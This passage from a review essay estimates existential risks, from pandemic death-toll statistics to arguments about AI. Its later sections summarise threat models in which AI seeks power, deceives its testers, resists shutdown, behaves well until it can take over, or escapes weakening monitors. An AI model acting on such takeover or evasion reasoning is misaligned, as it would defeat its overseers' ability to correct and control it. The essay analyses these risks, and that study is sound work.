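*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) refitted the same 72 epidemics and got a threshold of about 33,000 deaths and an *α* of 0.34. With these values, an epidemic that kills ten times as many people is only 2.2 times rarer. When *α* is below 1, the average death toll is infinite because rare, huge epidemics contribute more to the average than all the common ones. Cirillo and Taleb therefore warn against comparing pandemics with car accidents, whose death toll varies far less.

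But Corral found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits the data about equally well. The table uses his fitted values to show what share of epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people would exceed each death toll.

| Deaths | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 21% |
| 10 million | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 3.8% | 1.6% |
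| 1 billion | 1.7% | 0.25% |
| 8 billion | 0.84% | 0.035% |

The two curves nearly agree for epidemics of up to 10 million deaths, where there are many examples, but they differ 24-fold at 8 billion deaths. The deadliest epidemic in the data, the Black Death, killed roughly 140 million people, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right beyond that, and the estimated risk depends largely on which one we choose.

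Both curves probably exaggerate the risk of extinction. The list has about one epidemic every ten years between 1485 and 2000. At that rate, the power law gives a 1 in 1,200 chance each year of more than 8 billion deaths, and the log-normal gives 1 in 28,000. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years makes a natural extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 a year very unlikely, and one above 1 in 87,000 fairly unlikely. The curves probably become inaccurate when an epidemic starts to run out of people to infect. Modern epidemics could also be more dangerous than ancient ones, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, but this seems a less likely explanation for the difference.

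Cirillo and Taleb adjust their power law so that no epidemic can kill more people than exist. Corral points out that this changes even the largest recorded death toll by only about 1%, so we can't tell from past epidemics whether the adjustment is right. The list of past epidemics also has large gaps. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and small epidemics are much less likely than large ones to have been recorded.

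Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a fuller list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because modern treatments and vaccines ended many later epidemics. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population. Among the largest events, they again found a power law, with an exponent of 0.71, which makes an epidemic a hundred times as intense about 26 times rarer.

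They also allowed the number of epidemics per year to change, since it varied ninefold over the period. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would happen every 91 years on average at the early twentieth-century rate, and every 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate. An insurance model cited in *Pandemic risk* gives a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of an influenza outbreak on that scale, or one every 100 to 200 years. Estimates therefore differ by a factor of two to four even for a kind of event that has happened before.

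In a conference abstract on the same work, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now happen at least once every 12,000 years. They assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to develop and begin distributing. That is at least 0.8% a century, about 80 times Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics. Survivors might recover from most such pandemics, which would explain some of the difference. But killing half of humanity in a year would take an epidemic almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense in their data.

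Simulation is an alternative to curve-fitting. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. The simulations rely on assumptions about how diseases start and spread instead of a guess about the shape of the curve, and researchers can at least check those assumptions one at a time.

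### Three estimates of extinction risk

Natural disease could in principle cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that disease wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and that some Native American peoples lost over 90% of their population after Europeans arrived. But to kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach remote communities, overcome even rare genetic resistance, and defeat every countermeasure. Very deadly natural pathogens also tend to spread less well. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry more about engineered pathogens, which might be very deadly and still spread well. They estimated the extinction risk in three ways.

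One estimate uses the 2008 Oxford survey, whose respondents gave natural pandemics a 0.05% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and engineered pandemics a 2% chance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat these figures as the two ends of a range, although each is for a different kind of pandemic.

Another estimate starts from Gryphon Scientific's figure for the yearly chance that a research accident in the United States causes a pandemic. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research is American, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. It also assumes that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics leads to an existential catastrophe. The paper calls this number "somewhat arbitrary" and says it is meant to be very conservative.

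The remaining estimate extends a power law for terrorist attacks with an exponent of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 14 in a million. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million. It would make more sense to add these figures, because terrorism and war are separate dangers, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat them as a range. The extension is also far more extreme than the one for epidemics. By Leigh's count, bioterrorists killed nine people in fifty years, and the calculation extends the curve to attacks that kill 5 billion.

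| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.13 to $5 |
| Pathogen research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power law | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. The last column gives the cost of reducing the risk by bringing every country's health systems up to minimum international standards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put this at $250 billion for a century of protection, and assume that it would cut the extinction risk by 1%. Their formula is

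cost per life-year = *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the total cost, *N* the expected number of catastrophes in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each and *R* the proportional reduction in risk. For *L* they use 10^16 life-years, roughly what 10 billion people would live through if humanity lasted as long as *Homo erectus*. With the survey's 2%, the cost is $250 billion/(0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01), or 12.5 cents per life-year.

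The same programme looks much less cost-effective at preventing ordinary attacks. Even if one attack per century killed 10,000 to 100,000 people, the programme would cost at least $250,000 per life-year saved. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reasonably conclude that biosecurity spending should concentrate on the worst cases.

Whether biosecurity spending is better value than ordinary healthcare depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If future benefits are discounted at 5% a year, the cost per life-year is $1,300 to $52,000 using figures from an informal 2008 survey, but at least $190,000 using either of the other two estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat anything below $100,000 as a reasonable purchase in a rich country, and only the survey's figures meet that threshold. Leigh's summary, that their case remains substantial even after steep discounting, is therefore true only if we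 trust the survey.

The programme might be worth paying for anyway, because it would also reduce the harm from natural pandemics, a benefit the comparison leaves out. Suppose one pandemic a century kills 25 million people, roughly the toll of Covid-19, and each victim loses ten years of healthy life. If the programme prevented a fifth of that harm, in line with a World Bank estimate cited in the paper, it would save 50 million life-years at a cost of $5,000 each.

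### Clancy's model of science and danger

Most medical and economic progress depends on science, but science also makes it possible to engineer pathogens. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether the world would be better off if science stopped for a year. In his model, new biotechnology begins a "time of perils" in about 15 years, and from then on everyone faces an added risk of death *d* each year. A one-year pause would delay the start of this period by a year, but also delay the benefits of research.

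Clancy first explains the trade-off with a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Discoveries take an average of 74 years to reach people around the world, so only the grandchild benefits from this year's research. A year of science raises the grandchild's income by 0.25%, which Clancy counts as a 0.125% gain in lifetime welfare, and longer life adds another 0.26%. The danger arrives sooner and threatens the child as well. If the child dies young, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger with a chance *d* of killing the child brings an expected loss of 2*d*. Science is worth continuing if 2*d* is less than 0.125% + 0.26%, so *d* must be below about 0.2% a year.

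The full model covers everyone in the world and gives a break-even *d* of 0.13% to 0.15%, depending on how Clancy models health. It also includes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of research. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and other extinctions and economic upheavals account for the rest. AI therefore enters the calculation only as something that could end the dangerous period. Clancy mentions that AI may make biological weapons easier to develop but doesn't model this separately.

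### From forecasts to a yearly risk

To estimate *d*, Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts for engineered pathogens. These cover every future, including ones where AI transforms the economy or kills everyone first. He therefore estimates the chance that the present period ends by 2100, by adding the forecast for extinction from other causes to the forecast that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year. He assumes that engineered pandemics can't happen after the period ends, so he divides the forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens by the chance that the period lasts until 2100. He spreads the result evenly over the years from the start of the time of perils to 2100.

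| | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that the present period ends by 2100 | 30.1% | 3.65% |
| Extinction by 2100 if the period lasts | 1.43% | 0.01% |
| Start of the time of perils | 2037 | 2038 |
| Extinction risk per year from then on | 0.0229% | 0.00016% |
| Risk of death per year from then on | 0.0460% | 0.0041% |
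| Risk of death per year before then | 0.0075% | 0.0020% |
| Added risk of death per year (*d*) | 0.0385% | 0.0021% |

The risk of death includes pandemics that fall short of extinction. Clancy assumes that those killing 1–10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that larger ones kill 20%. For the experts, the yearly risk of death in the time of perils is

0.49% × 2% + 0.067% × 20% + 0.0229% × 100% = 0.046%.

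For the superforecasters, it is

0.07% × 2% + 0.0128% × 20% + 0.00016% × 100% = 0.0041%.

Subtracting the present risk gives *d*. The experts' *d* is about 18 times the superforecasters', but their estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 143 times as high. Extinction makes up more than half of the experts' *d* and less than a tenth of the superforecasters'.

The experts' figures also imply that 1 in 26 engineered pandemics killing over 1% of humanity would cause extinction, while the superforecasters' imply 1 in 500. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is much lower, but it also covers milder pandemics.

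Some of the inputs are poorly matched. Most of the experts' 30.1% is a 25% forecast of explosive growth, which came from the tournament's AI experts, not its biorisk experts. The assumption that transformative AI would end the danger is also questionable, because a world with very advanced AI might be better at stopping pandemics but might also contain more people able to start one.

### How the result depends on the forecasters

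If we count only the added deaths, science is clearly worth continuing, because even the lower break-even value of *d*, 0.13%, is more than three times the experts' estimate and about 60 times the superforecasters'.

Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy everything that might come after the present period. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present welfare. In the version of his model with more realistic health gains, a year of science is worth about 8 days of world welfare on the experts' figures and 11 days on the superforecasters', after subtracting the added deaths. If the later future is worth 1,000 years, an extra year of danger reduces welfare by about 83 days on the experts' figures, so pausing science is better, but by only about half a day on the superforecasters' figures, so science should continue.

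On the experts' figures, a pause is worthwhile if the later future is worth more than about 95 years. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years. In the simpler version of the model, these thresholds are 472 and 91,000 years. Many people would value the future somewhere between the two groups' thresholds, and for them the answer depends on which group they believe. The experts' 1% is the median of only seven answers, so it is a very weak basis for deciding whether to slow down science.

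Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that people who worried more about AI also gave higher odds for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. He also cites a study in which experts forecast biological attacks for 2013–2022. Their central estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. This is only slight evidence of pessimism, because one attack would not be surprising if the expected number were 2.75.

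Even if Clancy is right to favour the superforecasters, the experts' estimate still matters, because a 1 in 4 chance that it is right gives an average extinction risk of about 0.006% a year, 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy also thinks a pause in science might not help, because the dangerous discoveries may already have been made and because faster science might shorten the time of perils by producing better defences. After allowing for these possibilities, he puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He accepts that the losses in those cases could still outweigh the gains in the rest, but he doesn't trust a model so far from historical experience to settle the question.

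### What AI changes

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and the tournament's questions may have missed some of the ways AI could matter. Williams notes that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and biological attacks but very different ones for extinction. Perhaps one group didn't reconcile its extinction forecast with its other answers, or perhaps the experts had in mind a risk that none of those questions covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

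More recent work gives reasons to expect a higher risk. In his 2026 lecture, Leigh argues that bioterrorists have killed few people mainly because they lacked the ability, and that AI may be removing this obstacle. He cites de Lima and Quaresma (2025), who argue that AI can lower barriers at several stages of misuse. Language models make specialist knowledge easier to get, and biological design tools make the engineering easier. If Leigh is right, estimates based on past attacks are too low. AI should help small groups most, because governments already have trained staff and money. The same tools can also improve vaccines and disease surveillance. Leigh doesn't quantify the overall effect.

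In Clancy's model, AI would have to raise the added risk of death to about 3.4 times what the experts expected, or 63 times what the superforecasters expected, before deaths alone cancelled out the benefits of science. But if the extra danger came from AI making existing knowledge easier to use, pausing biological research would do little to prevent it, so the risk could rise a lot without strengthening the case for a pause.

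Mirror life, which the Lancet Commission left off its list, is even harder to assess. None of the methods above would give a useful figure, because there are no past outbreaks to fit a curve to and no accidents to count, and the tournament didn't ask about it separately. The lack of past harm isn't reassuring, since the danger would begin only once somebody made a viable organism. Leaving mirror life out of a total because its risk can't be estimated in effect gives it a probability of zero.

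## How large is the risk from AI?

No AI has ever seized control of a country or killed a large part of humanity, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival limit how high the risk from natural hazards could plausibly be, but they provide no such limit for machines that people are only now building. The behaviour of today's AI systems isn't a reliable guide either, because a system that is too weak to take control has little to gain from trying and might behave well whatever its goals are.

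Estimates of the risk from AI are based on arguments about how capable AI will become, whether its goals will match what people intend (whether it will be "aligned"), and whether people will be able to control it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument. Money, computing power and political influence are useful for almost any goal. An AI that plans ahead and understands this would have a reason to seek them, even if nobody told it to. If its goals conflicted with human ones, it would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

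He splits the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
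| Alignment difficulty | Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Harmful power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

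Carlsmith is torn about how hard alignment will be. Developers train AI by selecting for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He also expects tests to reveal many problems before release, unless the system deceives the testers, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they can't trust.

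The 40% for disempowerment reflects that AI systems could cause $1 trillion of damage and still be far from taking over. That sum is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Humans might contain many failures on that scale and then pass stricter laws.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but he did not publish new values for the steps.

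### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

The steps aren't independent, and people may underestimate how much the truth of one should raise the probability of the next. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard, and that each of three steps has an 80% chance of going wrong if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Each step then has a 50% chance of going wrong on its own. Multiplying these chances gives 12.5%, but the probability that all three go wrong is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Once the first step has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance for the next step should be 68% rather than 50%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so his method accounts for this only if he adjusted each one far enough.

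The number of steps can also determine the answer. Someone who is reluctant to give any claim more than 80% can't get above 51% with three steps, 26% with six or 11% with ten. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. The check is weak because he was already used to the six-step version and deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Using fewer steps can also make the estimate too high, since a single broad claim may hide several conditions that all have to hold.

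A catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims is false. Someone might build such an AI out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or a less capable system might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as those caused by people misusing a system that obeys them.

These objections mostly suggest that 5% is too low, but Carlsmith also gives reasons why it might be too high. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it, and he thinks very specific pictures of the distant future usually turn out to be wrong.

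### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey covers people who build AI rather than people who study its risks. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied in October 2023. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which let the researchers test different wordings.

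| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

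The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

The answers aren't fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mentioning a specific route probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

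Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For machines being able to do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Only 15% of the people with working email addresses replied. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that worried researchers would not be more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. Still, if the mean estimate among people who did not reply were 5%, rather than the 16.2% among those who did, the mean for the whole group would be only about 7%.

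This effect can be large in a much more selective audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard University event, which used an adapted version of the question about AI advances. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience was probably unusually worried to begin with, as in the 2008 Oxford survey, although the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

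The Harvard comparison still relied on the 2023 researcher survey. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers apparently came to expect advanced AI sooner without changing their view of how dangerous it would be. Their date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, but the medians on both extinction questions that the surveys shared stayed the same, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between.

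### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026, a newer panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

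| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the median estimate of AI's share was about 30%. If AI's 2% risk with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is roughly 7%, so nearly all of the extra risk in the rapid scenario seems to come from AI.

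AI's share also depends on how forecasters classify catastrophes with several causes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every way a catastrophe could happen, so a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main other dangers as separate from AI.

The panel provides no clear evidence that experts have become more worried since 2022. The AI experts in that year's tournament gave a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. The two groups contained different people, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

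Well-known individuals often give much higher figures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI at 50%. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Hinton's estimate has no time frame and Christiano's warning doesn't include a probability, so neither can be compared directly with the forecasts above. Both are better evidence that serious researchers are alarmed than of how large the risk is.

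### Why do forecasters still disagree?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" participants, all experts on the subject, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

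The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover might not meet this definition, because a world run by AI could have an enormous economy and still contain many people. The concerned group's full estimate of existential risk from AI may therefore have been higher than 20%.

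Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither side moved far towards the other during the project.

The groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would by then cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These forecasts cover a broader range of outcomes as well as a longer period, so the agreement is less striking than it looks.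 But many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do terrible harm, even though they doubted it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

Two estimates can differ as much as 0.12% and 20% without an extreme disagreement about any one step. Suppose two people accept Carlsmith's values for feasibility and incentives, which multiply to 52%. One gives each of the other four steps a 22% chance, for a total risk of 0.12%, while the other gives each of them 79%, for a total of 20%. The second person's probability for each of those four steps is less than four times the first person's, but the total risk is more than 160 times as high.

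Some experts may also disagree because they haven't considered the same arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as power and survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. That could mean learning the arguments makes people worry, or that only worried people bother to learn them. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole disagreement, because the sceptics in the institute's project spent weeks discussing the arguments and remained sceptical.

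There was also little direct evidence about AI goals at the time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the objectives their developers set, but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. Forecasters therefore had to rely on their general views about how quickly the world changes and how well people respond to new dangers.

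### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on physical ways AI could cause human extinction, through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team used these three threats to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

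Humans are hard to exterminate because there are so many of them in so many places. Vermeer's team thought some people would survive even a nuclear war that an AI started. Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, although an AI could in principle have much stronger greenhouse gases manufactured. Pathogens are a bigger threat, a point repeated in ConsumerAffairs' summary of the findings, *RAND Scientist*. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and an AI would have to find and kill them too.

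The AI would also have to aim for extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help without revealing its plan, and keep itself running after humans were gone. Vermeer concludes that AI could cause human extinction but that doing so would be extremely difficult. He supports AI safety work but does not want to stop AI research.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could make some people kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and could take as long as it liked to find the survivors. This is a good reply to the argument about remote communities, because that argument is strongest against a single sudden attack. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, and an AI in that position might have no reason to kill everyone.

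The RAND study matters most for estimates of extinction. Carlsmith's 5.1% is the probability that humans permanently lose power, whether or not they survive. If half of such takeovers led to extinction, the extinction risk would be about 2.6%. Someone who accepts Vermeer's argument can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still worry about an existential catastrophe. The need for an AI to run without human help is more relevant to Carlsmith's disempowerment step, because an AI that depends on people to maintain its power stations and computers must keep at least some of them cooperative.

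### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would take control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Companies and governments adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so even very rapid progress in the laboratory would take a long time to affect the rest of society.

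Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Even an AI that solves problems better than any human can use only the money, machines and networks it can access. People can restrict that access, monitor the system and build in ways to shut it down. They could do this without first making sure that its goals are right, just as a bank limits what each employee can do without knowing who is honest.

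Carlsmith, despite his much greater concern, agrees with part of this. He questions some writers' argument that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans because humans' greater intelligence lets them dominate chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, he points out, but don't control what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how they build AI. Many useful tasks might need only collections of specialised tools that don't plan ahead, and this possibility accounts for much of the 20% probability he gives to the incentives step being false. People have also sometimes held back from using dangerous or troubling technology. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and people have avoided human cloning.

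He is less confident that restrictions would hold everywhere. Safe systems may cost more or do less, so careful companies could lose business to careless ones, and a few careless companies might be enough for a takeover. A misaligned system might also behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of taking over. Slow adoption gives little protection inside an AI company, which can use a new system for its own research as soon as the system exists.

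Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where organisations have time to learn from failures and can see what an AI is doing. Evidence from late 2026 has weakened both assumptions.

### What late 2026 adds

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates for AI milestones much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

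Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, which tests AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, using the most aggressive version of their model, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

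METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI alone would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Up to the summer, measurable progress had also been slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, at about 75% of its pace, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Other forecasters expected slower progress only months before the update. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from June, the median expert date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. But extrapolations of other trends, such as how much of its research Anthropic has automated, also point to superhuman AI researchers between 2027 and mid-2028.

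This evidence is most relevant to Carlsmith's feasibility step. If very capable AI arrived in the next few years, or even by 2050, his estimate of 65% by 2070 would look too low. The evidence also matters for harmful power-seeking and disempowerment, because faster progress leaves less time to learn from early failures. It doesn't show what goals the resulting systems would have.

Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocking anything harmful. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI also said that recent incidents, including one during its own tests, show that AI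 systems sometimes don't behave as their developers intend.

Weaker monitoring mainly affects alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many misaligned systems before release, and people can't correct a problem they don't see. The incidents are relevant to harmful power-seeking, though nothing close to $1 trillion of damage has followed, and they could lower the risk if developers respond well. AISI's findings are not evidence that AI systems seek power, but they do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on controls, which include monitoring.

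According to the same report, developers increasingly use AI as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which supports Carlsmith's incentives step. Setting both feasibility and incentives to 100%, with his other values unchanged, raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%. If weaker monitoring also raised alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%, the total would be 14.8%. For the sceptic who gives each of the last four steps 22%, however, setting feasibility and incentives to 100% raises the total only from 0.12% to 0.23%.

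## How do economic models represent these risks?

Economists who model existential risk usually borrow their probabilities from surveys, from Ord or from one another. Most study one hazard in detail, usually AI, and combine all the others into a single constant. They can use such a model to work out what a ranking of the risks implies, but not to test whether the ranking is right.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

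The simplest way to include extinction is to give future welfare less weight because nobody may be alive to enjoy it. The best-known example is the Stern Review (2007), a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. It assumes a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from all causes combined.

Economists often discount future welfare simply because it comes later, too. If they do this at a yearly rate *ρ*, welfare *t* years from now has a weight of exp(−*ρt*). If humanity also faces a constant extinction hazard *m*, its chance of surviving that long is exp(−*mt*). Multiplying the two gives exp(−(*ρ* + *m*)*t*), so the hazard just adds to the discount rate. If every year brings the same welfare, the whole future is worth

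*V* = 1/(*ρ* + *m*)

years of present welfare. The table shows the result for two discount rates. It uses Stern's hazard and the yearly equivalent of Ord's 1 in 6.

| Discount rate (*ρ*) | No extinction risk | Stern's 0.1% a year | Ord's 0.18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 91 years | 85 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 500 years | 357 years |

Stern's hazard lowers the value of the future by 9% at the higher discount rate and by half at the lower one. At still higher rates, the distant future is worth almost nothing, whatever the hazard. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

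This formula depends only on the total hazard. A 0.1% risk from nuclear war has the same effect as a 0.1% risk from asteroids, so readers cannot infer a ranking of the risks from the result.

The formula also assumes that the hazard lasts forever, which is wrong for a transition risk. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a permanent hazard of 0.105% a year, equivalent to Ord's 10% for AI, lowers the value of the future by 51%. If AI instead poses a single 10% risk twenty years from now, the loss is 9.8%. At a discount rate of 1%, the two losses are 9.5% and 8.2%, so the mistake matters mainly to people who care about the distant future.

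### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. He calculates the largest such chance that people should accept in return for the growth. In slides on this work, Jones (2025) puts the limit at 33% for people with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption brings the same gain in welfare. The limit falls to 2% or less for more risk-averse people, for whom extra consumption loses its value faster. Because they are already well off, they would rather have more years of life than more consumption.

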